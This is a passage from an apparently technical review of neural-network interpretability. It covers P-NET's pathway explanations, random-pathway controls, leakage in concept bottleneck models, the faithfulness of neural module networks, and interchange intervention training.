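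A list of familiar names is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (2023) recommends sparse designs like KPNNs. But it also warns that researchers often present the recovery of known relationships as proof that a model is plausible, although even untrained networks can produce explanations that look meaningful.

### Training P-NET fifty more times

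In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) examined whether P-NET had similar problems by training it 50 more times with different random starting weights. All the networks predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a considerable number did not. In two of the pathway layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked only second across the retrained networks.

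DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores of two retrained networks ranged from 0.98 down to −0.98. At −0.98, the units with the highest scores in one network had the lowest scores in the other.

To measure the influence of the wiring, they trained P-NET on two kinds of artificial data:

- In the first, every gene was mutated and had extra copies in all metastatic tumours and in none of the primary ones, so the task was very easy.
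- In the second, they assigned the labels "metastatic" and "primary" at random, so there was nothing real to learn and the AUC on unseen cases was close to 0.5.

The real and random labels both produced clear rankings that hardly changed when the networks were retrained, so a stable ranking does not necessarily reflect the disease. The scores from the random labels were on a similar scale to those from the real labels and had a correlation of 0.48 with them.

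Elmarakeby and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They divided a unit's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. But Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that the scores still rose with a unit's reachability, meaning the number of other units with a path leading to it. Reachability influenced the scores more than the number of direct connections did.

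They instead averaged the scores over all the retrained networks and subtracted the scores obtained with random labels. *AR* and *MDM4* kept positive scores, but *TP53*'s was negative. They take this to mean that *TP53*'s high rank came from the wiring. A negative corrected score does not mean that P-NET ignores *TP53*, as the example with units A and B shows.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET to predict metastasis in four types of cancer. The uncorrected scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of each ranking had little to do with the particular disease. After correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47. The corrected scores may be more specific to each cancer, as Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude, but the correlations would also fall if the correction added noise. Correlations between repeated corrected scores for the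 same cancer would help to distinguish these explanations.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired models. They found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly, and only one whose developers had compared its explanations with those it gave when trained on shuffled labels.

### Replacing the pathways with random ones

If the wiring matters because it reflects real biology, random wiring with the same number of connections should do worse. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues tested this on 15 published models in *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025). They replaced each pathway's genes with the same number of genes drawn at random, and randomised the connections between pathways similarly. They then trained the original and randomised versions on 20 random splits of the data. The table shows the average results for six of the models, with a range where they randomised different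 sets of connections.

| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| BINN | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937 to 0.958 |
| PINNet | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

None of the 15 models did significantly better with the real pathways, and three did significantly better with random ones. Caranzano and colleagues chose the settings for the original models and reused them for the random versions, which, if anything, should have favoured the real pathways. They also tried 30 different randomisations for five of the models and got similar results.

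A comparison that finds no significant difference can still miss a small one. P-NET's AUC varied by about 0.02 between splits, so a real advantage of 0.01 could have gone unnoticed. Averages can also hide larger differences. For MPVNN, a model of cancer survival, random pathways raised the score from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer.

The title also claims more than this comparison can show. Both versions were equally sparse, so their similar accuracy suggests that the real pathways were unnecessary, but not that sparsity helped. P-NET's advantage over fully connected networks in small samples is some evidence that it did. When Caranzano and colleagues varied the sparsity of five random networks between 60% and 99%, the level found in real pathways was never significantly better than the best alternative, and for two models it was significantly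 worse. But they compared the levels on the test data, which gives the best alternative an unfair advantage.

Fortelny and Bock's shuffled networks, by contrast, usually predicted less accurately than the real network. Their KPNN was not among the 15 models. Their shuffling preserved the number of connections of every unit, whereas Caranzano and colleagues' procedure preserves the size of each pathway but not the number of pathways each gene belongs to. P-NET's accuracy may also be less sensitive to random pathways because its gene layer contributes its own prediction.

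### What equal accuracy shows about the explanations

Suppose pathway P contains genes 1 and 2, and pathway Q contains genes 3 and 4. A network has one unit for each pathway and adds the units' outputs. In the randomly wired version, the unit labelled P receives genes 1 and 3, and the unit labelled Q receives genes 2 and 4. Each gene's input x is 1 if the gene is altered in the tumour and 0 if not.

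| True risk | Can the real wiring fit it? | Can the random wiring fit it? |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 | Yes | Yes |
| x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 | Yes | No |

In the first row, unit P of the real network can count the altered genes in pathway P, so its name may be correct. The same name is wrong in the random network, yet the two networks are equally accurate. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the names are right, though the equal accuracy doesn't show that the real network's units are misnamed.

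In the second row, genes matter only in combination with others from the same pathway, and the random network fails because no unit receives both genes of a pair. So when random and pathway-based networks are similarly accurate in practice, this suggests that the models gained little from such combinations. The combinations may be rare, the databases may list the wrong genes, or there may be too few patients to learn from. In networks with hundreds of overlapping pathways, random groups will also bring some of the right genes together by chance.

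Sample size is a plausible explanation for most of the models, since 13 of the 15 used at most 1,218 samples for any one task. But PathDNN used almost 200,000, and it still did slightly better with random pathways.

Caranzano and colleagues also compared explanations, but only for genes and other inputs. Of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 had a known link to tumours when it used the real pathways and 20 when it used random ones. The correlation between the rankings from the real and random versions was 0.40 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN. Retraining a network with the same wiring can also change its rankings, so it is hard to tell whether these correlations are high or low without knowing the correlation between two identically wired networks.

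Caranzano and colleagues considered a comparison meaningless for PathCNN, whose explanations rank whole pathways, because the random groups no longer corresponded to pathways. Under random wiring, the pathway units in the other models no longer correspond to pathways either. The experiment therefore shows that useful gene rankings do not require the real wiring, but it leaves open whether the pathway units represent what their names suggest. Caranzano and colleagues suspect that some do not, because sparse connections could lead a unit to combine several unrelated signals, as in superposition.

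### Planting a signal and looking for it

Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), a group that includes some of P-NET's developers, tested P-NET's explanations on data with known answers in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*. They planted two kinds of signal in the data. Some genes had a higher average value in one class than in the other. Other genes had the same average in both classes but formed groups whose values rose and fell together in only one class.

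P-NET found the first kind more easily. With 1,000 samples, strengthening the second kind rarely improved its predictions, but with 10,000 it could learn from the second kind alone. This supports the idea that most of the datasets in the random-pathway study were too small to reveal what correct gene groups could add.

The gene scores also reflected what P-NET had learned. When Miller and colleagues changed the frequency of mutations in a single gene, P-NET ranked that gene first whenever the network predicted better than chance. When there was no signal, the gene still ranked higher if its mutations were more common. A ranking from a network that predicts poorly can therefore look informative when it is not.

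A low score does not show that a gene is irrelevant. In one test with 10,000 samples, P-NET recovered 80% of the genes whose only signal was in their correlations. When Miller and colleagues kept that signal the same but made the differences in the other genes' averages much larger, P-NET recovered only 60%, because the larger differences provided an easier way to predict the outcome.

Miller and colleagues also gave P-NET data on inherited mutations alongside the tumour mutations. Its predictions did not improve, but *BRCA2*, a gene with a known inherited link to metastatic prostate cancer, rose from 388th to 78th among 4,854 genes. They regard this as a better explanation at the same accuracy. Like the *MDM4* experiments, these results support the ranking of genes. A comparable test of the pathway units would have to plant a signal in one pathway and check that its unit responds while the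 units for pathways with some of the same genes do not.

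## Do named concepts and modules do what their names say?

P-NET's developers named its hidden units after pathways, but training never compared a unit's value with any measurement of its pathway. A designer who has labels for the intermediate variables can train each unit to match its label and then check how often the two match.

### Predicting the answer from labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, and then predicts the answer from these concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

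ŷ = f(g(x))

Here g turns an input x, such as an X-ray of a knee, into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and f turns those concepts into the prediction ŷ. An ordinary network can be converted into such a model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and penalising each unit for differing from its concept's label. The labels are needed only for training.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, it identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training f and g:

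| Training | How g learns | How f learns | X-ray error (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | From concept labels | From the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | From concept labels | From g's predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | From concept labels and answers | Together with g | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | – | – | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A smaller λ gives the concept labels less influence on the model, and when λ is zero the model becomes an ordinary network.

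The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but lowered it by a few percentage points on the birds. The sequential model trained on a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts from the ordinary network after training, by fitting a linear formula to its hidden units. This gave an average concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models, so naming the concepts in advance made them easier to find.

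### Correcting a concept by hand

Users of such a model can overwrite a predicted concept and recalculate the answer. Suppose f computes the arthritis grade as 0.8 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs. If g predicts 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs, the grade is 2.0. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set spurs to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.6.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error after all ten corrections, probably because its f was trained on true concepts. But in a joint model with a λ of 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse. This model's units matched their labels less closely, so f had not learned to use correct values.

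These interventions act on the model rather than the patient, so, as Koh and colleagues note, correcting "swelling" can improve the predicted grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

### How a "yes" can carry a second message

Concept bottleneck models usually pass f a score between 0 and 1, or an unbounded number that can be converted to such a score, rather than a yes or no. This value can contain more information than the concept's name suggests, which is called leakage.

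Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using one concept, "has fur". The true concept is useless for this, because it is always "yes". But g could output 0.81 for every cat and 0.83 for every dog. Both scores mean "yes", and f can compute

100 × (score − 0.82)

which is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs.

Training on the concept labels barely penalizes this code. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is minus the natural logarithm of its score. If g gave every animal a score of 0.82, the average penalty would be 0.1985. If it gave half the animals 0.81 and half 0.83, the average would be the same to four decimals. The corresponding penalty for guessing between cat and dog is 0.693, and the code lets f reduce it almost to zero.

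Suppose someone confirms that a cat has fur and sets its fur score to 1. The formula then gives 100 × 0.18 = 18, so the model classifies the cat as a dog with near certainty. The error occurs because the correction, though accurate, erases the extra information hidden in the score.

Leakage can occur without joint training. A detector's score usually depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the scores therefore preserve some of the structure of the original data, which f can use.

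### Predicting odd numbers from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained g to recognise fours and fives using images that contained neither, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". They then fixed g and trained f to predict from g's two scores whether each digit was odd or even. f reached 69% accuracy, although two constant labels could only have given 50%.

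Another experiment used concepts with no meaning. Each concept recorded which side of a randomly placed boundary an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A concept bottleneck model can therefore predict well even if its concepts have little to do with the answer. The middle column shows that a long list of concepts can give accurate predictions without explaining anything. Mahinpei and colleagues also take it as evidence that yes-or-no concepts can leak, but this uses "leak" too loosely, because a label for one side of a boundary contains exactly the information in its definition.

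Another experiment left out a concept that the task required. Three independent numbers x, y and z were each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the model had to predict whether at least two were positive. Its only concepts were "x is positive" and "y is positive". When x and y have different signs, which happens half the time, the answer depends on z, which the concepts don't cover. The best possible AUC from the true concepts is therefore 0.875, which an ordinary network reached when given the true concept labels. A jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept units also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit that encoded only its named concept would have scored 0.5.

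Mahinpei and colleagues hoped that an extra, unnamed unit would take over the information about z, but it did so inconsistently from one training run to the next, and the named units still contained information about one another. Making the units uncorrelated did not solve the problem either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as a normally distributed input with a mean of zero and its square do.

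### One concept that does the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the knee X-rays to look for leakage. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. If the bottleneck worked, the model should not have done much better than this predictor. The table shows the root mean squared error for two of the concepts and for all ten together.

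| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint model was about as accurate as Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which had no concepts. Yet the true value of concept 10 was among the least informative of the ten, so the joint model's unit for that concept must have carried other information about the knee. The independent model stayed close to the true values, as expected, because its f was not trained on g's scores and could not learn to use extra information encoded in them.

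Margeloiu and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients and similar methods to see which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept. The "wing pattern" units responded to the whole bird, and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg, even in the independent model. They warn that these methods may be unsuitable for concept bottleneck models.

The labels may also be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, to remove labelling errors. A network that recognises the species from its beak can then predict the wing pattern without using the part of the image that shows the wing. High accuracy on the concept labels would not reveal this, which would show only if someone tested the model on a bird with an unusual combination of parts.

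### Passing on only yes or no

The obvious remedy is to give f yes-or-no values, which Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) call hard concepts in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train f on the true concepts. To make a prediction, they sample many yes-or-no combinations from g's probabilities, apply f to each and average the results.

This makes the fur code almost useless. If "fur" has a probability of 0.81 for cats and 0.83 for dogs, f receives "yes" in 81% of the draws for cats and 83% for dogs. The average predicted probability of "dog" can therefore differ by at most 0.02 between cats and dogs, for any f.

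Hard models have a different weakness when concepts depend on each other. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, each with a probability of 50%. If the model samples the two concepts independently, a quarter of the samples will have both and a quarter will have neither. Havasi and colleagues avoid this by predicting the concepts one after another, each based on the image and the concepts already sampled. After sampling "fur", the model can give "scales" a probability of zero.

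The table shows their results for the birds. The middle column counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Scores, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Scores, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third model almost never got every concept right but still identified 82% of the birds. Koh and colleagues had used the same λ and reported an average concept error of only 3.1%. With 112 concepts, that is about 3.5 mistakes per photograph, so the average error can be low even when hardly any description is entirely correct.

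Some of the differences in the table do not come from leakage. The independent model and the simple hard model both train g on the concept labels alone, so leakage cannot explain why one got 48.1% and the other 68.0%. The reason may be that Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the independent one for 60.

Havasi and colleagues' results for corrections are more direct evidence. As they corrected more concepts, the hard models improved, but sequential and joint models that used scores soon got worse and still made mistakes when every concept was right. Predicting the concepts one after another is slower, though. On hospital records with 22 concepts, each pass through the data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

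### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Hard concepts cannot make up for a missing one. Havasi and colleagues therefore let f use some additional yes-or-no units without names, called a side channel, and measure how much of the relevant information the named concepts c contain:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I(y; c) is the mutual information between the answer and the concepts, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty about y from knowing c. I(y; c, x) is the reduction from knowing the input as well. In the example with three numbers, yes and no are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the signs of the numbers x and y determines the answer half the time and otherwise leaves yes and no equally likely, so I(y; c) is 0.5 bits. The complete input removes the whole bit, so C is 0.5.

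When Havasi and colleagues removed concepts from the list, the side channel made the hard models as accurate as the leaky ones. Corrections worked about as well with the side channel as without it in their experiments, although Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might make corrections ineffective because it could contain the same concept again. But a prediction that relies on the side channel is only partially explained, and C indicates how partial the explanation is. The model can also make predictions without the side channel, though somewhat less accurately.

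### Newer measures and remedies

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes an information-theoretic measure of leakage. In the fur example, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true concept contains no information about the species but the score contains one bit, so the whole bit has leaked.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary training requires only that one can predict the concept from its unit, so the unit can also contain much else. The paper's Minimal CBMs add the reverse requirement, that one can predict the unit's value from the concept. For "has fur", the best prediction of the score would be 0.82, so 0.81 and 0.83 would both be penalized. How well this works presumably depends on the strength of the penalty, because f can amplify even a difference of 0.01.

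*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with written descriptions. One model writes a caption for each image, and a separate text classifier predicts the answer from the caption. The captioning model is not trained on the classifier's errors, so it is not pushed to develop a code. A caption can still mention anything in the picture, including a background that happens to go with one class, but a reader can see this in the text.

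Another approach keeps the scores and models how the concepts vary together. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier model that does this with a multivariate normal distribution, and notes that predicting concepts one at a time is slower.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the view that all leakage is undesirable. Mahinpei and colleagues had already suggested using leakage to check the list of concepts. If scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values do, the list may be irrelevant or incomplete, and experts can try to improve it. Leakage may also be acceptable to someone who only wants accurate predictions, but it makes "the model predicted this because the animal has fur" an unfaithful explanation.

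### Wiring the concepts as a causal graph

A standard concept bottleneck model treats its concepts as a flat list. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), De Felice and colleagues arrange the concepts in a causal graph instead, and Dominici and colleagues' Causal Concept Graph Models take a similar approach. The graph can come from an expert, from data or from background knowledge such as scientific texts. De Felice and colleagues combine data with background knowledge, and report that their model responds better to corrections than flat models and is about as accurate.

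Causal links between concepts change what a correction does. Suppose infection causes fever, and fever causes a fast pulse. If a nurse corrects the model's value for fever, a flat model changes the predicted risk only by the direct effect of fever, whereas a model with these links also adds the indirect effect through the pulse.

Correcting a misreading differs from intervening on the patient, though. If a nurse finds that a patient has a fever, an infection becomes more likely, but raising the patient's temperature in a sauna would not cause one. A model that only passes changes from causes to effects handles the sauna correctly, but it does not raise its estimate of infection after the nurse's reading. Havasi and colleagues' method suits the nurse's correction better because it can revise earlier concepts in light of later ones.

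A graph also does not prevent leakage. The difference between a fever score of 0.81 and one of 0.83 could carry hidden information along an arrow just as it could in a flat list. A graph learned from observational data may also be wrong in ways we cannot detect from that data, as in the diet and blood pressure example.

### Language models with named concepts

A 2026 position paper, *From Found to Designed*, notes that language-model researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a model's core structure. This is difficult partly because predicting text requires far more information than any short list of concepts contains. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and several attempts to reduce it.

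One attempt adds an unnamed pathway beside the concepts. To keep the concepts out of this pathway, the designers train an adversary to recover them from it, while training the model to make the adversary fail. This follows a suggestion by Koh and colleagues. Success shows only that this adversary could not find the concepts, and a stronger one might. Another attempt represents each concept as a list of numbers, so it can express different senses of a word, but this widens the bottleneck and leaves more room for information that does not belong there.

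*Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a language model as the second stage, which predicts the label from the meanings of the concepts, given in words, without further training. Besides correcting individual values, users can add or remove concepts and give the language model advice.

The largest model of this kind appears to be Steerling, a language model with over 100,000 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a goal of millions of concepts and says that earlier designs were substantially smaller and had far fewer concepts. A larger vocabulary reduces the need for leakage because more things have names. But it also makes the names harder to check, since a person spending one minute on each of 100,000 concepts would need almost 1,700 hours.

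### Building a program from modules

Concept bottleneck models use the same concepts for every input. A neural module network instead assembles a different sequence of steps for each question. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The `find` module should locate all the dogs in the picture, `filter` should keep the black ones, and `count` should count each group. If the two numbers are equal, the sentence is true.

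The modules are usually trained only on whether the final answer is right. Suppose a program checks whether all the dogs in a picture are black, and the picture contains three dogs, two of them black. If `find` locates only the two black dogs, `filter` keeps both, and the program compares 2 with 2 and wrongly answers "true". But if `find` locates three dogs at one point in the program and two at another, or `count` ignores its input and uses the picture directly, the answer can be right for reasons that the program does not show.

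*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules do the jobs in their names. The visual task was to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. An object detector proposes boxes around possible objects, then `find` and `filter` give each box a probability. The researchers supplied correct programs, so any mistake had to come from the modules. For 536 examples, people drew the boxes that each module should have selected.

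The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of selected boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of correct boxes that the module selected). If a picture has three dogs and `find` selects two boxes, one of which contains a dog, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4. Because the proposed boxes do not always fit the objects, the highest possible average F1 was 0.89.

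| Version | Correct answers | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` adds the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first version was almost as accurate as a network without modules, which got 71.7%. But its modules rarely selected the right boxes, so its program would have given readers a clear but mostly wrong explanation.

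### What made the modules more faithful

The largest single improvement came from weakening `count`. The flexible version receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can find and filter objects itself. The simplest version only adds up the probabilities, so training has to correct a wrong count by changing the output of `find` or `filter`. But this version counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that may not exist. The third version learns to discount such boxes, with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features.

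In their second change, Subramanian and colleagues removed the surrounding words before computing a word's representation. Language networks usually represent each word together with its context, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may already contain "red". `find[car]` could then select only red cars, making `filter[red]` redundant. In one example about llamas eating, `find[llamas]` had selected none of the llamas, presumably because it was searching for ones that were eating. With the isolated word, it selected them.

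Finally, they pretrained `find` and `filter` on other images for which the correct boxes were known. Together, the three changes raised the score of `find` from 0.12 to 0.52 and that of `filter` from 0.20 to 0.41. The score of `relocate`, which moves from one object to a related one, fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

A low score can mean that a module does a different job or that it does the right job badly. `find` scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, which are small and rare in the data. If a module searches for safety pins but misses them, its name is still accurate, and the program still describes the network's steps, even though one is done badly. The scores therefore do not separate faithfulness from competence. Even a high score does not show that the program describes the network correctly, because later modules may not use a correct output as intended. Researchers can test this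 by swapping internal values between inputs.

### Modules for questions about text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on questions about written passages, such as which touchdown in a football report was the longest. Each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The score sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities on the phrases the module should have selected, so lower is better. A probability of 0.5 on a single correct phrase gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. With two correct phrases, even a perfect module scores 1.39, because it can put only half the probability on each.

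The average score was 11.2 when training used correct programs for some of the questions but no labels for the modules. Adding labels for some modules' outputs, which simple rules had extracted from the text, improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5. The F1 of the answers was 65.3 without these labels and 65.7 with them, on a scale of 0 to 100. The labels covered only modules that find numbers and dates, but `find` and `filter` also improved.

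The choice of modules also mattered. Without the modules for sorting and comparing, the module score was 8.4. `find[touchdown]` then has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself, although its name implies that it finds all of them. The `extract-answer` module caused the opposite problem, because it could answer the question directly without using any of the other steps. In networks trained without correct programs, removing it improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the F1 of the answers from 63.5 to 60.8. The module helped with questions that the named steps could not handle, but it also took over work that they could have done.

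Subramanian and colleagues tested whether faithful modules cope better with new combinations of steps. On the images, the least faithful network tended to do best on longer programs and unfamiliar combinations of modules. On the text, they trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", and tested them on minimums and "less than". Labels for the modules raised the F1 of the answers from 32.3 to 78.3. Both kinds of question require finding the right numbers in the passage, which the labels taught, so the gain may come from that skill and not from faithfulness in general.

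## Can training make internal units play their assigned causal roles?

An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's internal values with those it had on another input. In a neural module network, for example, a researcher could replace the boxes `find` selected with those it selected in another picture. If the program describes the network correctly, it should predict how the final answer changes.

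### Swapping one floor's area for another's

In the floor example, the algorithm multiplies length by width to get the area, then multiplies the area by the price. The table shows a base floor, a source floor, and the result of giving the base the source's area.

| Run | Length, width, price | Area | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2, 3, 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Source | 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Base with the source's area | 2, 3, 5 | 8 | 40 |

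To apply the same test to a network, a researcher first runs the network on the source and records the values of the units assigned to the area. The researcher then runs the network on the base, but overwrites those units with the recorded values. The network passes if it outputs 40, however it encodes the area. If the units store 2 × area + 3, for example, the swap inserts 19, which the later layers decode as an area of 8.

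A network implements an algorithm if intervening on matched parts of both always gives matching outputs. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction also divides the units into separate groups, one for each variable and one for units with no role. There are usually too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers sample some and report the interchange accuracy, the percentage of swaps that give matching outputs.

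Checking a unit against its label is a weaker test. Suppose a unit's value always equals the area, but the later layers don't use it and instead compute the cost from length and width through other units. The unit would match its label, but the swap would leave the output at 30.

In a network with the strict wiring m = g(length, width) and cost = h(m, price), this cannot happen. After the swap, the network computes h(g(4, 2), 5), which is also what it computes for an ordinary floor with length 4, width 2 and price 5. It therefore passes every swap if it predicts the cost correctly for all combinations of inputs. It would pass even if m were two numbers that copied length and width, and a network with one of the rival wirings would pass the test for its own algorithm. The test is therefore most informative for networks without such wiring, in which price can influence the "area" units and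 length can bypass them.

### Training a network on the swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the test into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). It minimises

Σ_(b,s) Loss( IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here C is the algorithm, N is the network, V is an intermediate variable and Π(V) is the group of units assigned to it. IntInv is the output for base b after a value is swapped in from source s. In the two-floor example, the algorithm outputs 40. If the network outputs 35, training adjusts its weights to bring the output closer to 40, including the weights that produced the swapped value in the source run. Researchers usually combine this loss with the ordinary loss for correct answers.

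Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and it answers "true" if

(0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2) + (0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2) − 1

is above zero. The first bracket is hidden unit 1, which should represent x_1, and the second is hidden unit 2, which should represent x_2. The network answers all four possible inputs correctly. The table shows the swaps of unit 1 for which the answer should be "true", because x_1 is 1 in the source and x_2 is 1 in the base.

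| Source (x_1, x_2) | Base (x_1, x_2) | Total before IIT | Total after one step of IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Before IIT, three of these four swaps give the wrong answer, because the network relies on the contribution of 0.05 that each unit receives from the other's input. Swaps of unit 2 produce three more errors, so 26 of the 32 possible swaps give the correct answer, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. A single training step on one swap raises the accuracy to 100%.

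The two weights of 0.05 remain afterwards. Unit 1 still contains some information about x_2, but no longer enough to change an answer. Interchange accuracy can therefore be perfect despite leakage. Geiger and colleagues prove that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the loss itself is zero. They consider one intermediate variable at a time, so the proof does not cover swapping several at once.

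### Did the networks learn the algorithm?

In the first full experiment, each input consisted of four handwritten digits in a square. The top left digit determined which of the others was the answer: 0 to 3 meant top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The training pictures never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and some digits were similarly missing from each of the two bottom positions, so the test required recognising digits in positions where they had not appeared during training.

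Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of an image network into quadrants and assigned each to the digit in the matching quadrant of the image. They compared IIT with multi-task training, in which a small classifier identifies each digit from its quadrant of the layer, much as in concept supervision. They also tried data augmentation, which creates new training images by moving the digit images themselves.

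| Training | Correct answers, test | Interchange accuracy, training | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT, without swaps between quadrants | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

In the full version of IIT, a swap can also move a digit's values to a different quadrant, for example from the bottom left of one picture to the top right of another. Without these swaps (fourth row), the network implemented the algorithm almost perfectly on the training pictures but failed on the test. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from practice with digits in new positions. Data augmentation also provides this practice, and IIT did only three percentage points better than data augmentation.

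The second task was to follow a command on a grid, such as walking to a small red circle. The tests used new directions, longer routes and new combinations of colours or sizes with other properties. The table shows the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct.

| Training | Colour | Size | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Multi-task | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
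| IIT | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

The combination worked best, but it failed on most new directions and longer routes. Its interchange accuracy was 75.3% for new sizes and only 8.5% for longer routes, so the algorithm poorly describes what the network does on those routes.

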